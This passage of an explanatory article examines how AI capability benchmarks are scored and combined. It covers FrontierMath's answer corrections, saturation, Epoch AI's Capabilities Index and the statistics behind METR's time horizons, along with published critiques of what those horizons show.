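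Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that the correction raised all scores and left the rankings mostly unchanged. An example shows why this is plausible. Suppose 20 of 100 problems have wrong reference answers. A strong model that can solve 90% of the problems gets credit for 72, and a weak one that can solve 30% gets credit for 24. The order is right, but both scores are too low, and the gap between the models shrinks from 60 points to 48 because the grader rejects more correct answers from the stronger model.

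Errors of this kind therefore undermine success rates, the size of a lead and any claim that a problem is beyond current AI. A ranking can still be right if the lead is large. After a benchmark is corrected, evaluators have to rescore the older models on the new version to measure progress, because part of any rise from an old score to a new one comes from the corrections.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Zhu cites a 2026 study of sixty benchmarks, which found that nearly half were saturated and that older ones were more likely to be. The corrected Tier 4 of FrontierMath was close to saturated from the start. Digital Applied reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in June 2026, or about 38 of 43 problems, which left about five on which a later model could improve.

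Small differences between high scores may matter a great deal in use. Suppose one model fails on 3% of tasks and another on 1%. A company running thousands of such tasks would have three times as many failures to repair with the first model. But on a benchmark of 100 tasks, the expected scores are 97 and 99, and chance can easily reverse their order. The benchmark would need almost 400 independent tasks for the difference to reach two standard errors. Even a much larger test may not help if a few reference answers are wrong, because most of the remaining failures could be correct answers marked wrong.

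Once a benchmark is saturated, its scores can't be used to rank the leading models, and flat scores aren't evidence that progress has stopped. The scores still show that these models succeed on nearly all of the tasks and are well ahead of models that score 50%. Even a perfect score shows no more than that, because the benchmark contains no harder tasks.

### How a capability index combines benchmarks

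Saturation makes it difficult to compare models over long periods. Tests that suited old models are too easy for today's, and the old models all score near zero on tests that are hard enough now. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a study by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind that DeepMind paid for, explains the method.

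They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73% and a model two units above it scores 88%. With a steeper slope, scores rise from low to high over a narrower range of capability.

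Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a hard one has a difficulty of 2, both with a slope of 1. One model took only the easy benchmark and scored 27%, which gives it a capability of −1. Another took only the hard one and scored 50%, which gives it a capability of 2. The method can place them three units apart because other models took both benchmarks, and those models' scores show how much harder the second one is.

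Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. A computer searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explained 81% of the variation in scores on average.

The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Predictions stay the same if the same number is added to every capability and difficulty, or if they are all doubled and the slopes are halved. The researchers fixed both by giving WinoGrande, an old benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-5 scores 2.65 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 or 1.97, depending on the version. Epoch's public index uses different units, in which GPT-5 scores 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130. GPT-5's score is at least a third higher on the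 first scale but 15% higher on the second, so the index can't be used to say that one model is some percentage more capable than another.

The index also inherits faults from its benchmarks. It leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. A single number also hides specialisation. Claude models tend to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while some of Google's Gemini models show the reverse. A buyer who needs image analysis could choose the wrong model by relying on the index alone.

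### Whether equal gains in points are equal gains in ability

Stretching one part of the index's scale and squeezing another would leave the models in the same order, but it would change the distances between them, and trend claims depend on those distances.

The distances depend largely on the choice of curve. With a slope of 1, the curve in the formula places scores of 27%, 50%, 73% and 88% one unit apart from each other in sequence. On the complementary log-log, another common S-shaped curve, the same three steps measure 0.79, 0.64 and 0.48. A model that climbs one step a year improves steadily on the first curve but slows down on the second.

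Overlapping benchmarks offer some help in choosing a curve, since the right one should give similar distances between the same two models on different tests. But this works only if every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from its position and steepness. If the shapes can differ, the data determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

Even if researchers found the right curve, the index would measure how well models answer benchmark questions. Equal gains in answering mathematics questions may not be equal gains in mathematical ability, let alone in usefulness to a mathematician. School exams have the same limitation. A pupil who gets six questions right is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but few teachers would call the first pupil 50% better.

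The choice of benchmarks also distorts the index, because benchmark makers design their tests to separate current models. If models become good at multi-step reasoning, for example, and makers respond by publishing many new reasoning tests, the index gives more weight to what the newest models do best. It may then show faster progress even if their other abilities improve at the old pace.

These arguments apply to any attempt to infer general ability from a single scale. Epoch AI defends measuring trends on the grounds that an imperfect scale can still be useful for forecasting. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight possible growth curves by fitting each to early results and checking how well it predicts later ones. It does this for four measures: the Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set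 of machine-learning tasks.

Three of the four measures show strong evidence of acceleration since 2023, and WeirdML shows none. Two straight lines fit those three best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. The reasoning-model line rises two to three times as fast. Epoch AI cautions that the three measures focus on programming and mathematics, where developers have made a particular effort and computers can check the answers. It suggests that WeirdML may differ because models get only five attempts and no external tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in pace would be hard to detect.

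The earlier study by Ho and colleagues found that the pace of progress on the index nearly doubled from April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This result also warrants caution, because their method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average when they tested it on artificial data that had none. They recommend using the method to find possible accelerations that deserve a closer look.

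The WeirdML result fits two explanations equally well. AI progress may have accelerated only in the areas where developers concentrated their efforts, or the newer benchmarks may have exaggerated a more even rate of progress. Either way, the evidence supports a claim that scores on programming and mathematics benchmarks have risen faster since 2024, but not that AI ability in general has.

Some claims about pace do not require equal distances. The number of months before a competitor matches a model's score is the same however the scale is stretched. By contrast, the shape of a trend can change completely. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability on their index predicts its time horizon fairly well through this formula:

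time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The best models were gaining about 0.55 units a year, which appears as a straight line on a graph of the index. According to the formula, the same gain multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6 each year, which appears as an exponential curve. Both graphs can describe the same models improving at the same pace.

### Whether strong correlations support general claims

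Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which might seem to justify general claims despite each test's faults. Recent evidence comes from Zhu's two tests of the four work-like benchmarks, including GDPval, which uses assignments from real occupations. The two tests seemed to conflict. The data came from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in July 2026 and covered 96 model configurations, all with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Each configuration is a model at a particular reasoning-effort setting.

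The scores were strongly correlated, averaging 0.79 between pairs of benchmarks. The first test was for factors, hidden quantities that would explain why groups of scores rise and fall together. A factor's eigenvalue measures how much variation it accounts for, and with twelve benchmarks the eigenvalues add up to 12. The first factor's eigenvalue was 9.53, and the second's was 0.91, below the 1.57 needed to distinguish it from random data. After adjusting for release dates, still only one factor passed this check, so the work-like benchmarks had no factor of their own.

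Zhu extracted three factors, although no statistical rule justified that number. The four work-like benchmarks grouped together in this analysis, and Zhu treats the grouping as a hypothesis to test on new data.

The second test predicted each benchmark from the other eleven. A single average explained 77% of the variation in the work-like scores, and three factors explained 81%. Using three factors instead of the average reduced squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on scores with a variance of 1. This gain appeared only with the linear methods, which fitted best. The predictors for each work-like benchmark still included the other three, so the test cannot show whether the four as a group add anything to the academic ones.

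A single average is adequate for one kind of general claim. A model far ahead on most of these benchmarks will probably be ahead on another of the same sort, which is useful to someone choosing between an old model and a much newer one.

The correlation is less helpful for choosing between models of the same age. Among schoolchildren of all ages, height correlates strongly with vocabulary because both increase as children grow up, but the correlation is much weaker within a single class. AI models also improve in many ways at once from year to year. When Zhu removed the part of each score that release date predicts, the first factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of that fall is very uncertain, and its interval includes zero. The remaining common factor is still large, so release dates do not explain the whole correlation.

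A correlation among benchmarks is also weak evidence of how well a system will do work that none of them resembles. Most benchmarks use clear tasks with answers that can be scored quickly. Success at work may depend on finding out what a client wants or noticing that the instructions are wrong, and benchmarks can correlate with one another even if none of them tests these skills.

Models' benchmark scores can correlate highly with their success rates on real work even when those success rates are much lower. Suppose three models repair 70%, 80% and 90% of the bugs in a public benchmark, and 20%, 25% and 30% of the bugs in a company's own code. The correlation is perfect, and the best model on the benchmark is also the best on the company's code. But a manager who expects that model to repair 90% of the company's bugs will overestimate its success rate by 60 percentage points.

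## How a time horizon is calculated

Epoch AI's index ranks models using points that have no meaning outside the index. In March 2025, METR introduced a scale with a familiar unit, the time people need to do a task. To find a model's time horizon, METR times people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the model's success from the human times. The horizon is the human task time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, so it depends on the tasks, the people and the curve as well as on the AI system.

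### The tasks and the human times

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) starts with 170 tasks from three sets. A program scores every task.

| Set | Tasks | Human time | Example | Who supplied the times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick the shell script from four file names | METR employees |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Work out the rules for converting data files and write a script that applies them (56 minutes) | Mostly contractors |
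| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Make a program that trains a language model run faster | Contractors with a fixed time limit |

METR wrote the SWAA tasks to measure older models such as GPT-2, for which the other tasks are too hard.

The contractors, whom METR calls baseliners, were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. METR generally gave them the same instructions and tools as the AI systems and asked them to work as quickly as possible. It recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and paid bonuses for succeeding and for beating other baseliners' times. On each RE-Bench task, they had eight hours to get the best score they could. A model succeeds on a RE-Bench task if it matches the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours on it.

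For the other tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it predicted models' success better. It also suits how human times vary, since people take twice the typical time about as often as they take half. Researchers estimated the length of tasks that had no successful baseline, including 21 in the original set.

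Leaving out failed attempts makes hard tasks look shorter. Suppose ten people start a task, four finish in about three hours, and six give up after five. The task counts as three hours long, even though most people worked on it for five hours without finishing. On the longer tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded, so Kwa and colleagues expect that some of those lengths are underestimates.

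Kwa and colleagues left the failures out because many were weak evidence of how difficult a task was. The pay scheme encouraged baseliners to guess, or to give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. The baseliners' own horizon was only about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. The researchers consider this figure artificially low, so a model with a two-hour horizon has not necessarily overtaken the people METR timed.

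A task's measured length also depends on how well the person being timed knows the code. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors several problems from METR's software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the employees who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. A two-hour horizon therefore means two hours of work for a skilled person who is new to the code.

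### From repeated runs to a curve

METR originally ran each model about eight times per task and now runs it six times. Each run counts as a success or a failure. METR then fits this formula to each model's results:

P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the task's human time, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression in the exponent is zero and the formula gives 50%. METR uses natural logarithms, which changes b but not the horizon. The curve has the same S-shape as the one behind Epoch AI's index, but Epoch estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores, while METR measures difficulty by human time.

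Suppose a model has a horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6. A one-hour task is two halvings shorter than the horizon, so the predicted success rate is 1/(1 + e^(−1.2)), or 77%. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer, and the prediction is 23%.

To find the 80% horizon, set P to 0.8. The odds of success are then 4 to 1, which gives:

b × log₂(h/t) = ln 4 ≈ 1.386

log₂(h/t) = 1.386/0.6 ≈ 2.31

t = 4 hours/2^2.31 ≈ 48 minutes

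The same steps give a 99% horizon of just over a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

A computer searches for the values of h and b that make the observed successes and failures most probable. METR reduces the weight of similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes, by dividing each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

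### Why the 50% and 80% horizons are not independent

METR publishes both horizons, but they come from the same fitted curve. The general relation is:

80% horizon = h × 2^(−1.386/b)

With a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon is always about a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than their 50% horizons, and that the two grew at nearly the same pace, doubling every 204 and 207 days. The two doubling times are close whenever the slope changes little from model to model, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm the trend.

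Because the curve is shared, results on very short tasks can also change the 50% horizon. METR warns in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) that such details matter more as models approach the limits of the test. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that should have been easy for it, and the fitting procedure heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. The penalty for a failure is 3.0 points if the curve predicted 95% success, but 6.9 if it predicted 99.9%. To avoid the larger penalties, the procedure fits a flatter curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and, for a model near the top of the test's range, raises the 50% horizon.

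METR measured how failures on short tasks affect the time horizon by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. But its 50% horizon, the headline number, fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better.

### The confidence interval and the trend line

METR calculates confidence intervals with a method called the bootstrap. METR randomly samples task families from the original set, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It then samples tasks within those families and runs within those tasks, and fits the curve again. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times to see how much the horizons varied. The resulting interval accounts for chance in which tasks are in the set and how the runs turned out, but not for errors in the human times or a poor choice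 of curve.

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. In the original data, horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and doubled every 207 days, with an uncertainty interval of 166 to 240 days.

Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of this line than in any single model's horizon. If the tasks are unusually easy for AI systems, every horizon is too high, but the slope doesn't change. This holds only if the error is similar for old and new models, and METR's next set of tasks showed that it can differ.

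### Time Horizon 1.1 and its correction

In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total to 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives new estimates for 14 models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and the horizon of a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The trend became steeper because estimates rose for newer models and fell for older ones. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but this had little effect on the results.

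| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The trend since 2019 looks unchanged partly because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them. The start date matters more than the revision. The 89-day figure implies growth almost five times as fast per year as the 196-day figure, although both come from the same release. A claim about the pace of progress should therefore give the start date.

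METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them, but it considers the new set better overall. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals for strong models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimated time horizon. However, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. The narrower interval does not include the uncertainty in those human time estimates.

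METR later found a mistake in the fitting, which had included a penalty that grew with the square of the slope. Statisticians often use such penalties, called regularisation, to prevent extreme estimates, but this one made every curve too flat. METR's correction on 3 March 2026 lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less. The doubling times in the table predate the correction. A 20% cut is only about a third of one doubling, so the correction affects recent horizons more than the long-term growth rate.

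### How far other choices move the result

After finding the mistake, METR checked how much its other choices mattered.

| Choice or source of error | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the set | Often a factor of two in either direction |
| A different reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Leaving out the tasks that METR has published | Usually within 10%, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 |
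| Correcting for errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower for leading models, with 0% to 60% possible |
| Treating every task over 8 hours as 8 hours long | 10% to 15% lower for recent models |

Without the published tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon falls from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Nearly all of this difference of almost five hours comes from RE-Bench, a handful of tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5. METR suspects that the model is good at this type of work, which involves optimising programs. Contamination could also explain the difference, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the published tasks, and simple checks by METR found no sign that the model had memorised them.

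The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual times are within a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. Errors this large make the longest tasks look longer than they are, because a task is more likely to be among the longest if its recorded time is too high. Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect, and METR has not yet included them in the calculation, so the direction of the combined error is unclear.

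Using ordinary averages instead of geometric means would raise the horizons. Given the spread METR found in human times, the ordinary average for a task that many people had completed would be about 36% higher than the geometric mean. If every task's measured length increased by the same factor, every horizon would too, and the doubling time would stay the same.

When METR both left out the published tasks and adjusted for errors in the human times, its estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 5 hours and 20 minutes, still just inside the original confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR concludes that most reasonable alternatives lower recent 50% horizons but keep them within their confidence intervals, and that the choice of tasks remains a larger source of uncertainty. The 12-hour estimate is good evidence that Opus 4.6 can complete some tasks that take people many hours,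 but poor evidence that its horizon is 12 hours rather than 7.

METR also tested how well different curves predict results on task families left out of the fit. An S-shaped curve with the same slope for every model predicted them best. With a shared slope, the ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons is the same for every model, so the 80% horizon adds no information about how models compare.

### Whether equal multiples are equal steps

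METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They kept the shared slope but replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve f:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = a − b × f(log₂ t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, and a is the system's ability. The curve f converts the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI. METR's method uses a straight line for f, while Nguyen and Fithian estimate its shape from the data, with the constraint that difficulty never decreases as human time increases.

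The fitted curve is nearly straight except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is almost flat. In that range, tasks that take people longer are, on average, hardly any harder for AI systems. This may be partly because people spend time on preliminaries. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

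Where the curve is flat, a small gain in ability produces a large increase in the horizon. Suppose the curve is a tenth as steep between 2 and 30 minutes as it is elsewhere. The gain in ability that raises the horizon from 2 to 30 minutes, almost four doublings, would then raise a one-hour horizon by only about 30%, to 79 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that it is much easier for AI to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

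On task families left out of the fit, the method made better predictions than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation, and for most individual systems the difference was too small to be certain. For the strongest systems, the two methods gave nearly the same curves. The flat region is therefore a reason to doubt the horizons METR reported for models of 2023 and 2024, but it hardly changes those for the latest models.

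Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each system's ability, a, on a scale chosen to resemble METR's. These values matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. The match is close because METR fits its straight line to a system's results on every task, and most of the tasks lie outside the flat region. A published horizon of 10 minutes can therefore be a good measure of a system's overall ability but an inaccurate estimate of the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

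They do not dispute that METR's numbers have grown exponentially, but they see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising in a straight line on tasks longer than 30 hours. The horizon could jump after a modest gain in ability if difficulty levels off again there, or stall if difficulty rises steeply.

### An alternative curve: exponential decay

METR chose its curve for convenience, and nothing about how AI systems work requires that shape. A simpler idea is that a system has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of human work. Its success rate would then halve each time the task became longer by a fixed amount, just as a radioactive sample loses half its atoms in each half-life. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) raised this possibility for METR's tasks. With a half-life of T, the formula is:

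P(success) = 2^(−t/T)

The two curves can have the same 50% horizon and still give very different predictions for long tasks. The table compares them for a 4-hour horizon, using a slope of 0.6 for METR's curve.

| Human time | METR's curve | Exponential decay |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% | 96% |
| 1 hour | 77% | 84% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% | 25% |
| 16 hours | 23% | 6% |
| 32 hours | 14% | 0.4% |

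Exponential decay also implies that the 80% horizon is 32% of the 50% horizon, or 77 minutes in this example. Kwa and colleagues found ratios of about 17% to 25%, which suggests that success on METR's tasks falls more gradually than it would under exponential decay. But this evidence is not strong, because the mistaken penalty and the errors in human times both made the 80% horizons too low.

In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Holmes and Schmitt (2026) compared the two curves on 50 problems from Project Euler, a website where people solve mathematical problems by writing programs. Their data contain 3,840 attempts by 26 AI configurations. They defined each problem's length as the geometric mean of the five fastest human solution times. To test exponential decay, they sorted the problems by length into six groups and compared each group's average success rate with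 the exponential curve.

For the 22 configurations with the most data, the exponential curve typically explained 92% of the variation between groups. It explained 99% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 but only 47% for GPT-5.1, and the researchers could not say why. The fit used only six groups, and the results depend on that number. GPT-5.4's half-life was 3.8 hours with five groups and 5.0 hours with eight.

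The two curves gave similar horizons for the three strongest models:

| Model | 50% horizon, METR's curve | Half-life, exponential decay |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.28 hours | 4.07 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.38 hours | 2.95 hours |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2.57 hours | 3.23 hours |

Opus 4.6 is ahead of Gemini on one curve and behind it on the other, so any claim that one is better at these problems depends on the choice of curve. Only three or four of the 50 problems were longer than these models' horizons on METR's curve, so there is little data to show which curve is right for long problems. METR's own tests also give little evidence about which curve is right. The Weibull curve METR tried, a more flexible version of exponential decay, predicted results on unseen task families about as well as its usual curve did.

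Holmes and Schmitt do not regard the good fit as proof that mistakes occur at a constant rate. Project Euler problems often depend on a single mathematical insight, and once a solver has found it, there is little work left to get wrong. A constant rate would be more plausible for long chains of similar steps.

The choice of human times affected the horizon far more than the choice of curve. Holmes and Schmitt used METR's curve to recalculate GPT-5.4's horizon from the same answers, but with different numbers of human solvers. The horizon was 2.7 hours when they used only the fastest person on each problem, 7.2 hours with the ten fastest and 107 hours with the fifty fastest. Project Euler measures times from when it publishes a problem, so the slower times may include hours or days before a person began work.

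## What a time horizon does and does not show

Most people see a time horizon as a point on a chart that doesn't show these choices. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes AI researchers and Wall Street investors studying METR's chart for signs that the boom is speeding up or fading. In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, wrote a note for METR on the method's limits. He still believes the core results, but he thinks many people overstate their precision and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. Five such conclusions are common.

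### Working unattended

The hours in a time horizon measure human work, though some readers take a four-hour horizon to mean that the AI can work by itself for four hours. Kwa describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace with a 50% success rate, and adds that models are usually much faster than people when they succeed. A model with a four-hour horizon might take 20 minutes to finish a task that takes a person four hours, or it might go wrong in the first five minutes.

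How long an agent runs is separate from its time horizon. An agent can run for three days and produce nothing useful, so a company's report that its agent worked for 30 hours cannot be compared with a 30-hour horizon. Comparing the two would require estimating how long a skilled person needs for the same work and counting how often the agent completes it.

"Unattended" also suggests that people can safely leave the system alone, but METR's tests offer little evidence of that. Very few of the original tasks penalize a single mistake. An agent that deletes the wrong file during a test fails one task, but the same mistake at a company might erase a customer's records.

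The claim is partly right, since a system that succeeds in METR's tests has done the whole task without human help.

### Any task of that length

Even on METR's own tasks, a model fails about half of those near its time horizon and some of the shorter ones, so people cannot count on it to complete every task shorter than its horizon.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, published in May 2026 after METR put Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects mainly to the 50% success threshold. He calls it arbitrary and argues that reliability is the central problem with generative AI, which a graph requiring only 50% success does not address. The chart is much less dramatic at 80% success, where Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Mythos Preview at about 4 hours.

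Kwa agrees with much of this. He says that some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are damaging and hard to spot. A 50% success rate is still useful where results are easy to check. The objection is therefore a reason against using the horizon to decide what to delegate, but not against using it to compare models.

A 99% horizon would be more useful for delegation, but METR's tasks cannot provide one. Kwa estimates that it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. A simple calculation gives a number of about that size. A model that fails 1% of the time has this chance of passing 300 independent tasks in a row:

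0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

Showing with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 successes in a row. METR's whole suite had fewer than 300 tasks in January 2026, and only 31 of them were long. A model that fails one long task in 20 would have about a 20% chance of passing all 31. To show a failure rate below 1% for each doubling in task length from one minute to 32 hours, METR would need about 300 tasks in each of about 11 length bands, or 3,300 tasks in total.

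Those tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. Suppose 2% of them have faulty graders that reject every answer. Even a perfect model would then score 98% on the shortest tasks, its curve would never reach 99%, and METR would estimate its 99% horizon as zero. They would also need to be diverse, because rare failures tend to come from unusual situations, which 300 variations on one task could easily miss.

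Collecting human completion times would also be expensive. According to Lee, METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. One attempt at each of 300 such tasks would cost at least $2.4 million, and many attempts would probably fail. Marcus is right that METR's tasks leave room to measure progress at success rates above 50%, but reliable figures for a 99% success rate would require a far larger test.

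Tasks that take people the same amount of time can also differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis point out that the time needed to count the words in a passage depends mostly on its length, while the time needed to answer a question depends on what the person already knows. They suggest that GPT-4 could succeed on half the tasks in each of two reasonable sets of such tasks, one averaging 30 seconds and the other 20 minutes. They conclude that its reported horizon of 4 minutes is arbitrary.

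*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR post that introduced the chart, reports that across METR's tasks as a whole, the time a task takes humans strongly predicts whether a model succeeds. But Marcus and Davis chose a good example, because GPT-4's horizon lies in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found almost no relationship between that time and success. The objection is weaker for recent models, but it becomes stronger again when the tasks change. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid software work, success did not correlate with a job's price, which is a rough proxy for its length.

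METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites differences listed in the original paper. A program can score every task, which leaves less room for open-ended goals and value judgements. The system doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, and it seldom has to manage a limited resource carefully. Mistakes rarely have serious consequences, and the environment usually changes only when the system changes it.

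Kwa and colleagues broke these differences down into 16 "messiness" factors and used them to score every task that takes people a minute or longer. They then compared models' results on the messier and tidier halves. Witkin reports that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. He argues that this should have been the headline result, because those tasks are closer to real work.

That figure describes models from early 2025 or before, and it does not isolate the effect of messiness if the messier tasks were also longer. Kwa and colleagues found that success rose at a similar pace in both halves, which is evidence that models were not improving only on tidy problems. Witkin's point, however, concerns the level of success rather than how fast it rose. A manager with messy work should still expect a lower success rate than the horizon suggests, perhaps much lower, because even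 METR's messier tasks are self-contained and a program can score them.

How much background knowledge a task needs also matters. METR's horizons are based on the times of people new to the code, and employees who know it are much faster. This may partly explain why Naam estimates that AI reaches 80% success on real tasks of only about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

A time horizon can also understate what a model can do. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member describes 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Agents have also written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run). These projects would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than a naive reading of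 the agents' time horizons would suggest.

These projects were very well specified. A C compiler has a detailed specification, and an agent can compile test programs to find its own mistakes. A horizon is therefore a reasonable first estimate of success on a new task that resembles METR's, but anyone who knows how clearly the task is defined and how easily the results can be checked should adjust that estimate, sometimes by a lot.

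### Fields other than software

The 16-hour figure is for software tasks, but people often drop the word "software" and say that AI can do 16-hour tasks. In July 2025 METR applied the same method to other fields, and Kwa summarises the results. Horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use, in which a model operates programs by looking at the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter.

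At that ratio, a model with a two-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of one to three minutes in visual computer use. Kwa attributes the gap to weaknesses such as poor perception. Models' skills are more uneven than people's, so a model that can do a two-hour programming task may be unable to find a button on a screen, as a human programmer could. One weak skill can make a model fail every task that depends on it, however short the task is.

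The comparison is more than a year old, and newer models may have narrowed the gap, but it shows why evaluators have to measure each field separately. Physical work is an even more extreme case. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

Marcus raises the same problem. He says METR's result certainly does not show that Mythos can do most things people do in 16 hours. His example is watching a new two-hour film and discussing its plot sensibly. He expects the methods behind recent gains to work best in coding and mathematics, where software can verify the answers.

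This objection is stronger against how people use the chart than against METR's research. Marcus and Davis praise the technical paper for discussing whether its tasks were representative, but they say METR's blog and tweets dropped the qualifications. METR did keep some of them in the launch post, where it said that models could not reliably handle even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as remote executive assistance, and that the connection between their rapid progress and real-world impact was unclear.

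Kwa gives another reason to expect higher scores on METR's tasks than on other work. Developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and any task that a program can score can become training material. Models therefore get a lot of practice on the kinds of tasks in benchmarks. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to make its tasks more realistic than AI companies' training environments, and Kwa thinks this would be hard.

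The result for mathematics fits this explanation, since programs can check many mathematical answers too. The result is evidence that the horizon extends to another field with clear right answers, but much weaker evidence about management or legal advice, where people may disagree about whether the work was done well.

### Doubling the horizon and doubling automation

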